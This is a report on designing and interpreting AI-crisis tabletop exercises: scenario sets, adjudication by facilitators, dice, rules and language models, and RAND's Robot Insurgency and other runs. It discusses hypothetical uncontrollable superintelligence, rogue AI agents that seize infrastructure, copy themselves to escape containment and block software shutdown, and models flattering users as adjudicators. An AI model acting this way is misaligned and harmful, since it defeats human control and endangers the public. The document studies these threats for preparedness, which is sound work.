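FlowGPT's European origin is also a large assumption. The Centre for Future Generations' *Towards European open digital ecosystems* judges that Mistral, the European developer of open-weight models, does not compete at the frontier, and estimates that Europe has 5–6% of the world's AI computing power and the United States roughly 75%. If the criminals were using an American model, a European cabinet would have less leverage. It might still get the developer to close accounts, which it could not do with open weights, but it would be asking a company it had not funded and might have to go through the US government. Organisers would need a third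 version of the scenario to prepare Europe for that case.

### Scenario sets

An organiser who is unsure about several factors can write a set of scenarios that differ in them. CIGI's workshop with the Privy Council Office used three: how fast AI capabilities grow, how reliably people can control the systems, and how many developers are at the frontier and how far apart they are. About 30 security officials, AI researchers and industry representatives discussed five scenarios for 2030:

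| Scenario | Assumed AI | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| AI Stall | About today's level, easier to control | Misuse |
| Precarious Precipice | Advanced but short of AGI, mostly controllable | Economic upheaval and gradual loss of human influence |
| Hypercompetition | Two or more controllable superintelligences | War |
| Hyperpower | One controllable superintelligence | Global tyranny |
| Rogue ASI | One or more uncontrollable superintelligences | Human extinction |

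Superintelligence, or ASI, here means AI that greatly exceeds human abilities. Hypercompetition and Hyperpower assume the same levels of capability and control, and differ only in the number of systems. That difference alone changes the main danger from war between rivals to rule by one of them. AI Stall and Rogue ASI differ in both capability and control, so a group that compared them could not tell which of its conclusions came from the capability and which from the loss of control.

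CIGI chose its five scenarios because they illustrate neglected risks, so they aren't a representative sample of possible futures. Governments have published their own sets. Policy Horizons Canada's *Foresight on AI* (2026) presents four scenarios as a way to question policy assumptions, not as predictions. Clingendael, a Dutch institute for international relations, follows the spread of open models into physical infrastructure. In its *AI lights up the port of Rotterdam*, models that use large amounts of energy and water put pressure on Dutch environmental targets, and no effective international rules govern their spread.

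The Centre for Future Generations used more factors. Between August 2024 and April 2025, its team listed 25 and kept nine that were as independent of one another as possible. Each is true or false, depending on a stated threshold. "Powerful open-weight models", for example, is true if the public can download at least one model that took more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations to train. "Automated AI R&D" is true if AI agents can make the whole process of AI research and development at least three times as fast, even if nobody uses them that way.

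The thresholds make the scenarios easier to compare, but they discard detail. One factor is whether the leading American developer is less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one. A two-week lead therefore counts the same as an eleven-month lead, although a government with eleven months to negotiate is in a much better position.

### Checking that the factors fit together

Nine yes-or-no factors give 2⁹ = 512 combinations, far too many to write up, and many of them make no sense. Analysts usually narrow them down by checking small groups of factors first, which is part of a method called morphological analysis. If two answers cannot both be true, the analyst can strike out every scenario that contains both. Nine factors make only 36 pairs to check. The original 25 would give about 34 million combinations but only 300 pairs.

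The Centre for Future Generations publishes four of the exclusions it made from its set of scenarios. The reasons for each are worth checking, because if an exclusion wrongly rules out a possible world, no exercise built on the set will include that world.

One exclusion follows almost entirely from logic. Unless there is an international agreement, a scenario cannot combine a narrow American lead over China with a clear front-runner, meaning a developer at least a year ahead of everyone else. An American front-runner would be at least a year ahead of its Chinese rivals, so the American lead would not be narrow. With an agreement, the front-runner could be an international consortium ahead of both countries. However, the think tank's explanation of this rule describes the "narrow" lead as at least a year, the opposite of its own definition. Under that description, one American company could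 meet both conditions.

The think tank excludes a US–Chinese arms race without automated AI research because it assumes that governments would not make AI a national security priority on that scale without the rapid gains such automation brings. But governments can also race towards a breakthrough they only expect, and the think tank's threshold for a race, projects of more than $10 billion on each side, does not require either project to succeed. An organiser who drops this combination would never ask how two governments might stop a race before either had automated any AI research.

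The think tank made two more exclusions based on what was worth writing about. It thought that whether anyone could align superhuman AI mattered less in worlds without automated research, so it kept only one of the two answers for those worlds. It also left out worlds with powerful open-weight models that nobody misuses on a large scale, which it considered plausible but less useful to policymakers. However, the pairing it lists for this exclusion is open weights with failing guardrails, which seems to be the world it meant to keep.

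The four rules, applied exactly as printed, reduce 512 combinations to 210. The team sorted the remaining combinations into about ten stories, which 20 outside experts helped to revise. For instance, the team first assumed that an arms race would end in acute conflict, but added an ending with a long stand-off after experts objected. The published set has five scenarios with two endings each and gives no probabilities.

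An organiser can safely discard combinations that are contradictory. Those that merely seem implausible or uninteresting are worth listing with the reason for leaving them out, so that someone who disagrees can put them back.

### Social factors and diffusion

The Centre for Future Generations considered two social factors, public backlash against AI and quick uptake, but included neither in its set of nine factors. It treated backlash as a cause that works through other factors, and uptake as mostly a result of them. Leaving both out keeps the set small, but makes it easy to assume that people will adopt a capable system as soon as it exists.

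NATO's FATE method (Futures Assessed alongside socio-Technical Evolutions) adds the social factors that speed up or slow down a technology's spread. For AI agents in water utilities, a shortage of engineers might speed adoption, while union opposition or unclear liability for accidents might slow it. Similar factors slow adoption in the think tank's Plateau scenario, where companies take years to build AI into complex work because they need custom software, security reviews and staff training.

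How widely an AI is used, and whether people can take over from it, can change the size of a crisis even if the AI stays the same. If 10% of a country's 1,000 water utilities let an agent control their pumps, a flaw in that agent threatens 100 utilities; at 60%, it threatens 600. A designer who writes only "AI agents are in wide use" hasn't specified how many utilities use the agent or whether they still employ people who can run the pumps by hand.

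### One model, five kinds of access

Suppose 600 water utilities have a weakness that a model can always find. Ten criminal groups want to exploit it, and each group that has the model can break into two utilities a day. Repair teams that have the model can find and fix the weakness at 20 utilities a day. Nobody wastes effort on a utility that the other side has already reached. The model's abilities never change.

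| Who has the model | Utilities breached | Days until all 600 are breached or repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Repair teams only | 0 | 30 |
| Everyone, through a closed service that bans the criminals after three days | 60 | 27 |
| Everyone, with open weights | 300 | 15 |
| Everyone, with open weights, after repair teams have had it for ten days | 200 | 20 |
| Criminals only | 600 | 30 |

In the closed service, each extra day before the developer finds and bans the criminals lets them breach another 20 utilities, so a government would want a fast way to report suspicious accounts. With open weights there are no accounts to ban, and the speed of repair matters instead. Doubling the number of repair teams would cut breaches from 300 to 200, and so would a ten-day head start. Getting that head start through early access to the model would probably be cheaper than doubling the teams, if the developer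 agreed to it.

The table keeps the number of criminal groups at ten, although an open release might attract more. With 30 groups, open weights would lead to 450 breaches, and the ten-day head start would prevent 150 of them.

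## How moves are resolved and outcomes decided

The table for the 600 water utilities covers only the five cases its author thought of. A player acting as a minister might give an order it doesn't cover, such as telling every utility to disconnect from the internet for three days. Somebody then has to decide how many utilities obey and how many the criminals breach anyway, and the players will base their next move on the answer.

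Epstein (2026), in *Thumb on the scale*, draws on military handbooks to classify adjudication by how much freedom the adjudicator has. Rigid adjudication determines results from rules and data set beforehand, free adjudication relies on the adjudicators' professional judgement, and semi-rigid adjudication starts from the rules but lets the lead adjudicator change or overrule the result. Epstein cites Stephen Downes-Martin, who chaired a working group on the validity of wargames and argues that adjudicators are the dominant players in a game, although organisers tend to assume they are impartial controllers. He therefore wants analysts to study adjudicators' behaviour as they study the players'.

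### A fixed storyline

An organiser can settle every outcome before play begins, as in Robot Insurgency, where the facilitator reads out the same second briefing whatever the players recommend. A designer can also write several versions of the next turn and use the one that matches the players' choice. Gruetzemacher and colleagues compare such predetermined outcomes to a Choose Your Own Adventure story.

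A fixed storyline requires no adjudication skill, and every group faces the same second turn, so organisers can compare their responses. But a fixed storyline can still imply that a move succeeded or failed. Suppose a group orders the largest cloud companies to close every account that runs the agents, and the next briefing reports that the agents have spread worldwide. The players get no explanation of why their order failed, and they may take this as evidence that closing accounts doesn't work. A facilitator can reduce this risk by telling them afterwards which events would have happened whatever they did.

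### Free judgement by a facilitator

In free adjudication, a player describes an action and its purpose, and the facilitator may ask how the player would carry it out. The facilitator then decides and describes the result, which becomes part of the scenario. The method is fast and can handle moves that nobody anticipated. In the 1820s, the Prussian wargame Kriegsspiel used tables and dice, but by the 1870s many umpires were using their own judgement instead because the rules were too slow.

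Intelligence Rising relies on this method for most of its important decisions. Its three senior facilitators differed slightly over how to resolve the safety of an advanced AI system and the nationalisation of a company. Even a small difference could matter at the end of a game. If a company builds the most advanced system first after assigning a fifth of its talent to safety, one facilitator might rule that this was enough to make the system safe, while another might rule that it was too little and the company loses control. Players would then draw opposite lessons about racing from the same choices.

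Gruetzemacher and colleagues conclude from their games that good futures almost always require coordination between actors with strong incentives to compete. That may well be true, but a facilitator who already believes it will tend to rule that systems built without coordination are unsafe, and the game's results will then appear to support that belief. The facilitators acknowledge that they also designed the game and may have pushed its stories in particular directions. They regularly exchanged lessons too, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent opinions would be.

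It is hard to tell how much the facilitators' rulings mattered. Facilitators completed a documentation form for only 17 of the 43 games. The form covered the main events and a ranking of themes such as espionage, but not the reason behind each ruling. Facilitators also resolved secret actions privately, so the other players could not object.

### Argued probabilities and dice

In a matrix game, once the players have argued for and against an action, the adjudicator or the group can turn the arguments into a probability of success instead of ruling directly. A facilitator who has to state a probability gives the players something specific to dispute. Somebody then rolls dice, and if the probability is 70%, a roll from 1 to 70 on percentile dice is a success. The facilitator describes the result, which everybody treats as fact.

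In a 2017 game set in Switzerland in 2035, Armasuisse decided outcomes by having people argue over how probable they were and then rolling dice. The dice allow unlikely events to happen and prevent the adjudicator from simply choosing an outcome, but the adjudicator can still favour one by giving it a high probability.

The wargame designer Tom Mouat recommends a version that spreads this power across the group. Participants estimate the odds independently and reveal their estimates at the same time, so nobody can copy a senior colleague. Groups of fewer than about 20 people use the median, so estimates of 30%, 40%, 70%, 80% and 90% would give odds of 70%. Mouat also records the spread, because disagreement can be informative. If the network engineers chose 30% and 40% and the lawyers chose the higher figures, the organisers would want to know why before they relied on the median.

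Small differences in these estimates compound into large ones when a plan has several necessary steps. To contain a group of AI agents, a government might have to find the machines that run them, obtain a legal order and disconnect the machines before the agents copy themselves elsewhere. If the steps are independent and each has probability *p* of success, the plan succeeds with probability *p*³.

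| Chance of success per step | Chance that the plan succeeds | Chance that it fails in all of four sessions |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.5% | 59% |
| 70% | 34% | 19% |
| 90% | 73% | 0.5% |

A difference of opinion about one probability can decide what lesson the organisers draw from an exercise. If four groups chose the same plan and carried it out equally well, they would probably all fail under an adjudicator who thinks 50% is reasonable, and the organisers might report that containment doesn't work. Under an adjudicator who prefers 90%, at least one group would almost certainly succeed, and most of them probably would.

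The number of rolls also affects a plan's chance of success. Replacing a single roll at 70% with six rolls at 70%, all of which must succeed, lowers that chance from 70% to 12%. Separate rolls assume that the steps succeed or fail independently. If the agents can read the officials' messages, for example, that might ruin every step, and a single roll to decide whether they can read them would be a better model. An adjudicator should therefore decide how many rolls a plan needs before anyone discusses the odds.

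### Written rules

In rigid adjudication, the designer writes the rules before the exercise. The adjudicator looks up the action, applies any adjustments, rolls dice if the rules require it and announces the result. Players can inspect the rules beforehand, and two adjudicators who apply them correctly to the same roll will reach the same result. But the rules contain assumptions, which can be harder to notice than a facilitator's opinion.

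In the exercise that Epstein studied, players state their chance of success, and a formula converts it into a target on a 20-sided die. A stated 60% gives a target of 9, which 12 of the 20 faces meet or exceed. The rules then add one to the roll for each reason in favour and subtract one for each reason against, up to a total of three either way, before a further adjustment for resources. Across 378 actions, players claimed an average chance of 58.5%, but their average chance under the rules was 74.3%. Since the target roughly reproduces the player's own claim, the increase must come mainly from the adjustments for arguments and resources. At these averages, the chance of success for a plan with three necessary steps would rise from 20% to 41%.

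Rear Admiral Ernest King, chief of the US Navy's Bureau of Aeronautics, recognised a similar problem in 1935. *Five Wargames Every Force Design Process Needs* (Ambler, Nix and Reese, 2026) recounts his remark that the wargame rules for aircraft reflected opinion as much as experience, because nobody had tested naval aviation in war. The rules mattered because games were the main means of education at the US Naval War College between the world wars and, according to the Hoover Institution, had many aircraft on both sides. The appendix on aircraft rules in Friedman's *Winning a Future War*, a history of these games, covers bombing, torpedo attacks, air combat and anti-aircraft fire.

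In a naval wargame, the rule for bombing has to determine how many bombs hit. If the designers set that number high, officers would learn that aircraft could destroy a fleet, and if they set it low, that battleships had little to fear. Playing the game couldn't show which number was right. Similarly, if a rule gives an AI agent a 30% chance of breaking into a network, playing the exercise can't show whether 30% is right.

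Ambler and colleagues suggest using physics-based tools and simulation to reduce the role of opinion, and want analysts to validate any remaining opinion before it influences a purchase. This approach works better for aircraft than for AI agents, because engineers can calculate an aircraft's range and payload.

They also argue that a game designed to find gaps in a military force needs some rigidity, because existing equipment has real limits. An organiser of an AI exercise could apply this to the human side, with rules that fix how many repair teams a country has and how long a court order takes. Players then couldn't argue for more engineers than the rules allow, and the adjudicator would judge only what the assumed system could do.

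### Millennium Challenge 2002

The people running an exercise can overrule the outcome its rules produce. In July and August 2002, US Joint Forces Command ran Millennium Challenge, an exercise that combined live forces with computer simulation and involved about 13,500 people. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine Corps lieutenant general, commanded the opposing force. He struck first with missiles and small boats, and the simulated attack sank much of the American fleet. The controllers then restored the ships and continued the exercise.

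Van Riper gave up his command during the exercise. In a message to colleagues that became public that August, he complained that the organisers had scripted almost all of it to ensure an American win. He also said that controllers had stopped his side from firing on aircraft carrying American troops. Vice Admiral Martin Mayer, deputy head of Joint Forces Command, denied that anyone had fixed the results. General Peter Pace, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, defended the decision to restore the fleet. He argued that the American side would have had nothing to do for the rest of the exercise if its ships had stayed sunk.

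Pace's argument is convincing if the purpose was to practise the later phases with thousands of people already assembled. But it doesn't resolve Van Riper's complaint about the test of the military's new concepts. After the controllers had restored the fleet, an American victory could show only what might happen if the fleet survived, and Van Riper's attack had put its survival in doubt.

A short AI exercise can run into the same problem. If a group shuts down every agent in the first ten minutes, the facilitator may bring some back so that the players have a crisis to discuss. This is a reasonable use of the players' time if the facilitator tells them and the organisers report the shutdown among the exercise's findings.

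### Language models as adjudicators

Organisers have begun using language models for some of this work. War Room (2026), the US Army War College's online journal, reports that a few of the college's seminars used them in the 2026 academic year to speed up adjudication, after earlier games with strict rules had produced mixed results. An organiser typically gives the model the scenario, the proposed move, the arguments and any earlier rulings. The model returns either a result or a difficulty for a dice roll, with reasons.

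*Shall We Play a Game?* (Matlin, Mahajan and colleagues, 2025) reviews 100 studies of AI in wargames and classifies the games by how much freedom players have and, separately, how much the adjudicator has. Computers have long handled games such as chess, which restrict both. Most exercises on future AI give freedom to both, and few researchers had tried to automate such games before language models became capable enough.

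Matlin and colleagues argue in their review that models are rapidly approaching human experts in strategic planning and will one day surpass them. But they base this view on other people's studies, and they also find that the field has no standard way to measure how well a model performs over a long game. They warn that models tend to escalate conflicts, lose coherence over long texts and change their behaviour with the wording of the prompt. The reasons a model gives may not be those that produced its answer. Models also tend to agree with their users, which is particularly harmful in an adjudicator. For example, an organiser who expects containment to fail might reveal this in the prompt and get rulings that confirm it.

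Epstein measured how much such rulings vary by having models rule again on the 378 actions from nine games, using the original die rolls. The games were runs of an exercise about the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, and their players followed a script. In one case, a player had claimed a 60% chance of success and rolled a 10. The written rules set a target of 9 and added 2 to the roll, so the action succeeded. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which could set its own target, set it at 12 and added nothing to the roll, so the same action failed.

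Each model also gave some different rulings when it judged the same actions again. When Anthropic's Opus 5 had to start from the written rules, 2.9% of outcomes changed, compared with 15.9% when it set the difficulty itself. The figures for Gemini were 6.1% and 13.5%. Replacing one model with the other changed only about three percentage points more outcomes than having the same model judge again, and nine games were too few to confirm even that difference. An organiser who wants consistent rulings would therefore do better to decide how much freedom to give the model before deciding which model to use.

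The overall success rate can hide these changes. Using the median estimate from a panel of four models reversed 40 of the 378 outcomes under the written rules, but the reversals went in both directions, so the number of successes rose only from 271 to 279. Yet a conclusion may depend on just a few actions. One of the exercise's published findings depended on 15 rulings, and every repeat run changed how often it appeared. The spread of the panel's estimates did not show which rulings were fragile, so Mouat's advice to record disagreement may be less useful when all the estimates come from models.

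Epstein's paper has not been through peer review, and he works with the project that runs the exercise. The paper measures how consistent the rulings were but not whether they were right, and a model could give the same wrong answer every time.

A model that narrates can also unintentionally bring back a fixed storyline. *CriticaLLM* (2026) describes a test of a fantasy role-playing game in which one language model narrated and a second rejected moves that broke the rules. The second model rejected at least one move by every player, and most of the rejections were legitimate. But most players reported that their choices had only a slight impact. The developers attribute this to a conflict between keeping the plot coherent and adapting it to what players want. The organisers of a serious exercise could easily overlook the same fault, because the narrator would still respond fluently to everything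 the players said.

### Language models as opponents

In November 2025, the National Security Institute at George Mason University had a language model play Russia against 15 NATO defence attachés and senior military representatives from 12 countries. In the scenario, a Russian drilling platform with a naval escort anchored inside Norway's exclusive economic zone near Svalbard. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) identifies the model as an off-the-shelf ChatGPT 4.0, which was already old at the time of the exercise. Its prompt assigned weights to Russian institutions and included a penalty for escalation, based on the risks of NATO retaliation, Chinese disapproval and unrest at home. A human gamemaster checked each move for obvious errors but did not rewrite it.

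The attachés and four outside experts on Russia found the model's behaviour coherent over the five turns and thought it combined military, diplomatic and economic pressure well. When Norway tried to board the platform, the model sent armed coast guard vessels, protested to the UN, banned exports of Arctic crude oil and staged footage that portrayed the boarding as aggression. The response split the allies between those who wanted to keep up the pressure and those who feared a defeat in public opinion.

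The reviewers also found the model too logical. It never made a nuclear threat, and its Russia had none of the corruption, delays and bad information that hamper the real one. The model also made factual errors. It offered Poland better terms for liquefied natural gas that Russia doesn't export there, and it based a "Scientific Safety Zone" on a maritime convention that, as the Latvian attaché pointed out, doesn't provide for one. A newer model might avoid such errors, but it wouldn't necessarily be a better guide to how Russia's leaders behave. No human team played Russia for comparison, so the exercise can't show whether experts would have done better.

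Wolfe counts the model's tendency to choose pressure below the threshold of open conflict among its successes. But the designers' prompt penalised escalation, so this caution should not be taken as evidence about Russia. Wolfe acknowledges that the penalty rewarded caution and suggests that models' tendency to produce rational, consensus-style answers is another likely cause. The designers could separate the two causes by rerunning the scenario without the penalty.

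An article in War on the Rocks argues that wargames played by language models provide data about the models, not about the human behaviour behind conflict. This objection is serious when a model plays Russia, but weaker when it plays a future AI system, because the organisers want to know how an AI might act. Even then, they would learn about a current model, which may behave quite differently from the assumed system.

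### What a log of rulings should record

Wolfe recommends that a model playing an adversary produce a "decision audit" every turn, with the alternatives it considered, why it rejected them and how its choice serves its objective. Adjudicators need a similar record. CNA's work on why wargames fail, which Epstein summarises, recommends writing down the major assumptions behind each assessment. A British military handbook adds the adjudicator's confidence and reasons. For the cloud accounts, an entry might look like this:

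| What to record | Example |
|---|---|
| Action and intended effect | Cloud companies close all accounts that run the agents within six hours, to stop the spread |
| Arguments for and against | The companies can recognise the agents' traffic; the agents also use stolen accounts |
| Assumption behind the ruling | The agents need about six hours to move to other machines |
| Estimates made before the roll | 30%, 40%, 70%, 80%, 90%; median 70% |
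| Confidence | Low, because nobody present knew how fast the agents could move |
| Roll and result | 82, so the action fails and the agents survive |
| Who ruled | The group; for a language model, its name, version, settings and full prompt |
| Changes to the result | None; otherwise who overruled it and why |
| Conclusions that depend on it | "Closing accounts did not contain the agents" |

The organisers can complete the last row after the exercise and count how many rulings support each conclusion. They can also give the same actions and rolls to another adjudicator. If that person put the chance of closing the accounts in time at 90%, the roll of 82 would become a success.

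## How requirements are drawn from what players do

RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises follow a fixed storyline, so they produce few rulings to log. The analysts instead derive requirements from what the players say. Smith and colleagues describe the procedure in their account of Robot Insurgency.

### From discussion to requirements

In each session, a notetaker records which judgements the players are trying to make, what information they look for, and which capabilities and playbooks they want. The notetaker also records needs that players imply but don't state outright. For example, if a player said that nobody in the room knew who had built the hijacked robots, the notetaker might record a need for a register of robots.

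Analysts who watched the sessions then compare the notes from several runs. They look for key issues, which are the judgements the players' decisions depended on. Each key issue becomes a requirement for information that the government could collect or analyse before a crisis. The capabilities and playbooks become candidates for research and investment.

Two analysts could reasonably draw different requirements from the same notes, especially when a need is only implied. An organiser can find out how much this matters by having two people work through the notes separately and comparing their lists.

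Girven counted 52 runs of nine scenarios in about a year, with more than 1,400 hours of play in total. That works out at 13 or 14 players per two-hour run.

### The four runs of Robot Insurgency

RAND held the four runs of Robot Insurgency over two months, with very different groups:

| Players | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former senior officials | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
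| Other current or former officials | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| Senior analysts | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Junior analysts | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 |
| Total | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 |

Only 17 of the 50 players had worked in government. Most players in run 3 were junior analysts, while everyone in run 4 was a current or former official. If both groups asked for the same thing, that is better evidence of a real need than agreement between two similar groups. But RAND mainly invited people who already worked on AI or were interested in it, and they may have found the scenario easier to believe than other officials would. None of the player categories covers people who run power or water networks, although many of the requests concerned those networks.

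In the first turn, besides the 26 deaths in Los Angeles, the players learned of disruption across the country and similar attacks worldwide. The government was considering shutting down digital systems to contain AI agents and taking military action against states that might be responsible. The players had to decide how to respond without knowing who had attacked, and how to prevent another attack.

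The second turn was set a week later, when the government attributed the attack to uncontrolled AI agents. Nobody knew the agents' goals, and the agents did not communicate. The facilitator asked the players to reconsider their earlier recommendations and say what they would do now.

The organisers made small changes to the scenario and the suggested courses of action between runs to sharpen the discussion. The four groups therefore did not face exactly the same exercise, and the published findings combine results from all four.

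### How the players came to ask for attribution

In every run, the players argued about who was responsible for the attack. If it was China, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to prevent Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If it was terrorists, they wanted a broad international coalition that included China. If it was an uncontrolled AI agent, they wanted China's immediate help to lock down networks before it spread further.

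Because the players could not prepare for war with China while asking it for close cooperation, several players in each run suggested that the government invest in ways to analyse and attribute AI-enabled attacks quickly. The analysts recorded "who did this?" as a key issue and "rapid AI and cyberanalysis" as a capability. They divided the capability into identifying an AI agent's origin or owner and finding out whether an attack was an accident.

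The second turn gave the players another reason to want this capability. Once they knew the agents were acting on their own, they wanted to capture copies and study them to find countermeasures. They were unsure who should do this work. Some suggested a government team, while others preferred a partnership with AI companies, which employ most of the experts. Either team would need data from the owners of the affected networks.

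Accurate attribution could be very valuable because the best response depends on who attacked. Suppose each targeted response achieves its full benefit if it fits the attacker and none if it doesn't. If the players think there is a 40% chance that China is responsible, a 40% chance that an uncontrolled AI agent is and a 20% chance that terrorists are, their best guess has a 40% chance of being right. A general defensive measure that achieves half the benefit whoever attacked would be better than guessing. Acting on an attribution team's answer would be better than the general measure only if the team was right more than half the time.

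The team must be right more often if a wrong response does harm. If that harm equals the good done by a right response, the team must be right more than 75% of the time, because 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. A mistaken mobilisation against China could do far more harm than a right response does good. An official who asks for "fast" attribution should also say how often it may be wrong.

However, the players asked for attribution in a scenario that deliberately withheld it. If the first briefing had named the attacker, the players might have put something else at the top of their list. The four runs are good evidence that officials' choices would depend on attribution if they lacked it, but the runs cannot show how often officials would lack it in real attacks.

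The fictional government also identified the agents within a week, without the capability the players requested. A new team would therefore save a few days, which would matter a great deal if the agents spread quickly but much less if they spread slowly. In the earlier example, 100 copies that grow by a factor of 1.3 every six hours would become 286 after one day and about 155,000 after a week.

### What else the players asked for

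Some of the other requests came up in every run, others in only one or two:

| Request | Runs in which players raised it |
|---|---|
| A way to shut down selected robots, vehicles and infrastructure controls | 4 |
| A way to counterattack the AI agents | 4 |
| Backup systems for critical infrastructure, such as finance, food and health care | 4 |
| A back channel to China about uncontrolled AI | 4 |
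| A playbook for developing AI defences during a cyberattack | 4, though only some players in each |
| A playbook for messages to the public | 2 |
| Communications that the agents cannot compromise | 1 |

The players also wanted ways to deter other states from exploiting the crisis, and rules of engagement for a threat that exists mainly in computer networks. They asked for estimates of the economic and social damage their own emergency measures would cause. They worried about further attacks, and leaned towards more aggressive responses because they didn't know whether more would come.

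The number of runs in which players make a request is a poor measure of its importance. Only one group said that the agents had probably compromised the world's telecommunications. But if that group was right, any plan that relied on coordinating with companies and allies would be at risk, whichever run it came from.

Players can also agree that a playbook is needed but disagree about what it should say. Both groups that discussed the public wanted a plan for communicating with it. Some players thought civilians should help, possibly by destroying dangerous machines, while others feared that vigilantes would destroy equipment needed to end the crisis. The requirement "Write a public messaging playbook" doesn't settle that dispute, so whoever writes the playbook will have to.

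The players also looked for responses that would make sense whoever had attacked. Smith and colleagues call these no-regret responses. A no-regret action is worth taking whichever of the considered explanations turns out to be true. The players proposed three:

- strengthening cyberdefences around critical infrastructure and military assets, such as command and communications systems
- isolating data centres that an attacker may have compromised
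- making plans to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and autonomous vehicles

Stronger defences and plans are good examples of no-regret actions, because both are useful against a state, terrorists or an AI agent, and plans cost relatively little. Isolating data centres is harder to justify as one. It may be the right response to any of the three attackers if the government knows which centres they have compromised. If the government guesses wrong, it could cut off hospitals and banks without stopping the attack, causing some of the damage the attacker intended.

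### Backcasting

Backcasting starts from an outcome and works backwards to what people could have done earlier to prevent it or limit the damage. RAND asks some groups to do this as well as play the crisis, and two of the Robot Insurgency groups used it to discuss shutdown switches.

A group could begin with the agents in control of a factory and ask why the operators didn't turn off the machines. Perhaps the only off switch was a software command, which the agents had blocked. The group would then ask why the machines had no physical switch, and might answer that no buyer or regulator had required one. These questions take the group from an order that a minister could give during the crisis to a rule that somebody would have had to adopt years earlier.

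The players also identified obstacles. Some argued that the switches would have to be physical, because a compromised machine might not respond to a shutdown command. Many robots come from abroad, so the government would need the cooperation of foreign manufacturers. Both groups also worried about security and civil rights, because officials or an intruder could abuse a switch that can disable any networked car.

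An organiser should ask players for dates as well as actions. If companies replace a tenth of their machines each year, a rule that applies only to new machines will cover about 15% of all their machines after 18 months. The rule would do little in a crisis at the end of RAND's 12-to-18-month horizon, so the government would also need a way to protect machines already in use.

Backcasting also tends to produce measures against the crisis the group has just played. A group that has seen agents seize factories will think of switches for factory machines but might overlook agents that steal money. The facilitator could ask the same players to work back from a different outcome, such as the agents failing to spread beyond the first network, and see which measures come up again.

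### Requests from the other scenarios

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarises six runs of an exercise about a race to AGI. Players first learn that China will spend $200 billion to achieve AGI within 12 months. An American company then says it has passed a performance threshold that represents AGI and asks for government support. The players wanted the government to be able to judge such technical claims and to have a framework for working with AI companies. To speed up American progress, they often recommended investment and looser energy regulation, and they identified ways to give the companies access to sensitive or even classified data.

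Two Moonshots also shows why analysts shouldn't turn every unresolved issue into a requirement for information. Players who worried most about falling behind China wanted to accelerate American AI or hold China back, while those more worried about safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with China. Better intelligence might change some of their minds, but someone with political authority still has to decide how much risk to humanity is acceptable in exchange for a lead over China.

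The players' recommendations also depended on how they defined AGI, since this affected how much time they thought they had. Government testers could find out what the company's system can do, but that would not settle a disagreement about what counts as AGI.

Viral Uplift was a larger exercise, with ten runs and 119 participants. In the scenario, an accident releases an AI-generated virus and causes a pandemic, while states and other groups try to acquire similar weapons. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) report that players disagreed about whether AI merely adds to biological threats or changes them fundamentally, and debated whether to restrict AI models or focus on the people who might misuse them. The players' highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning. This request depends less on the scenario's assumptions about AI than a request to restrict models would,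 because surveillance could also detect outbreaks unrelated to AI.

RAND's Business and Civil Society scenario puts players in the roles of business and civil society leaders, according to a summary on Society Speaks. They can ask what a company or charity should do without waiting for the government. In *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit*, Cibralic, Predd and Girven (2026) draw on five RAND tabletop exercises to propose such steps. They suggest that even smaller firms should name an executive responsible for AI, keep an inventory of how they use it and have procedures for people to override it in important uses. An auditor could check each of these fairly easily. Cibralic and colleagues also used interviews and published research, so their proposals come only partly from the exercises.

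Players in Two Moonshots and Robot Insurgency wanted the government to be able to analyse advanced AI, as did the European officials in the FlowGPT exercises that Shamir and colleagues describe. The same request in three different crises is better evidence than it would be in three more runs of one crisis. However, RAND helped design all three, and each leaves the players unsure about an important technical fact. An exercise that gives the government a trusted assessment from the start could show what players ask for without that uncertainty.

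### Wanting a capability and showing that it works

The players in Robot Insurgency asked for capabilities that they never got to use. All four groups wanted to counterattack the agents, for instance, but were unsure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating an infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which damage electronics. The groups' shared wish to counterattack is almost no evidence of whether any of these methods would stop agents that had already copied themselves across the world.

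Players could also ask for capabilities without having to give up, for example, backup systems for hospitals to pay for an attribution team. An organiser could make them choose by setting a budget and a price for each capability. Their choices would be better evidence of priorities than an open list, though they would depend on the prices and still wouldn't show that any of the capabilities would work.

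RAND plans to give some future groups the capabilities that earlier groups requested. These players might be able to attribute the attack quickly, or the government in their scenario might have already invested in protecting infrastructure. Other groups would criticise draft playbooks. Smith and colleagues want to learn which capabilities help and are therefore most important to develop.

If groups with fast attribution still can't agree on a response, attribution is probably not the main obstacle. If they agree quickly and act before the agents spread, the case for investing in fast attribution is stronger. Even then, the exercise assumes that the attribution is correct. Engineers and investigators would need real logs and software to find out whether a real team could trace an AI agent in a day.

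This kind of comparison also needs more than a few groups. With four groups, two with the capability and two without, one persuasive former official could easily account for the difference. RAND's short format makes it practical to run more groups.

### Five games for designing a military force

Military planners have a similar problem when they use wargames to decide what to buy. In 2019 the commandant of the US Marine Corps made wargaming central to a redesign of the service. The Corps ran 20 major wargames and several smaller ones in the first two years. But Ambler and colleagues point out that neither the Corps nor the Department of Defense has ever set out a formal order for such games. They propose a sequence of five, each of which answers a different question:

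1. **Problem.** Will the future bring a fundamentally different problem that requires a change in today's force? The players explore how the world might develop, and senior leaders decide whether to accept the resulting account of the problem.
2. **Concept.** Is there a way to deal with the problem? The organisers play the game once with existing methods and once with the proposed new concept, and give the players the same forces each time.
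3. **Gaps.** Can today's force carry out the concept? The players try to do so with existing equipment, and the organisers record where they fail.
4. **Requirements.** How large are the gaps? Analysts and technology developers join future users and collect the data they need to state how a solution must perform.
5. **Solutions.** Which systems meet the requirements? Future users, including younger and less experienced ones, try out representative options before anyone invests heavily in prototypes.

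Each game helps prevent a particular mistake in the next. In the third game, for example, the organisers should not offer the players new equipment. Players would focus on a promising device instead of the gaps. They would also tend to assume that a future problem needs the same kind of equipment as a past one.

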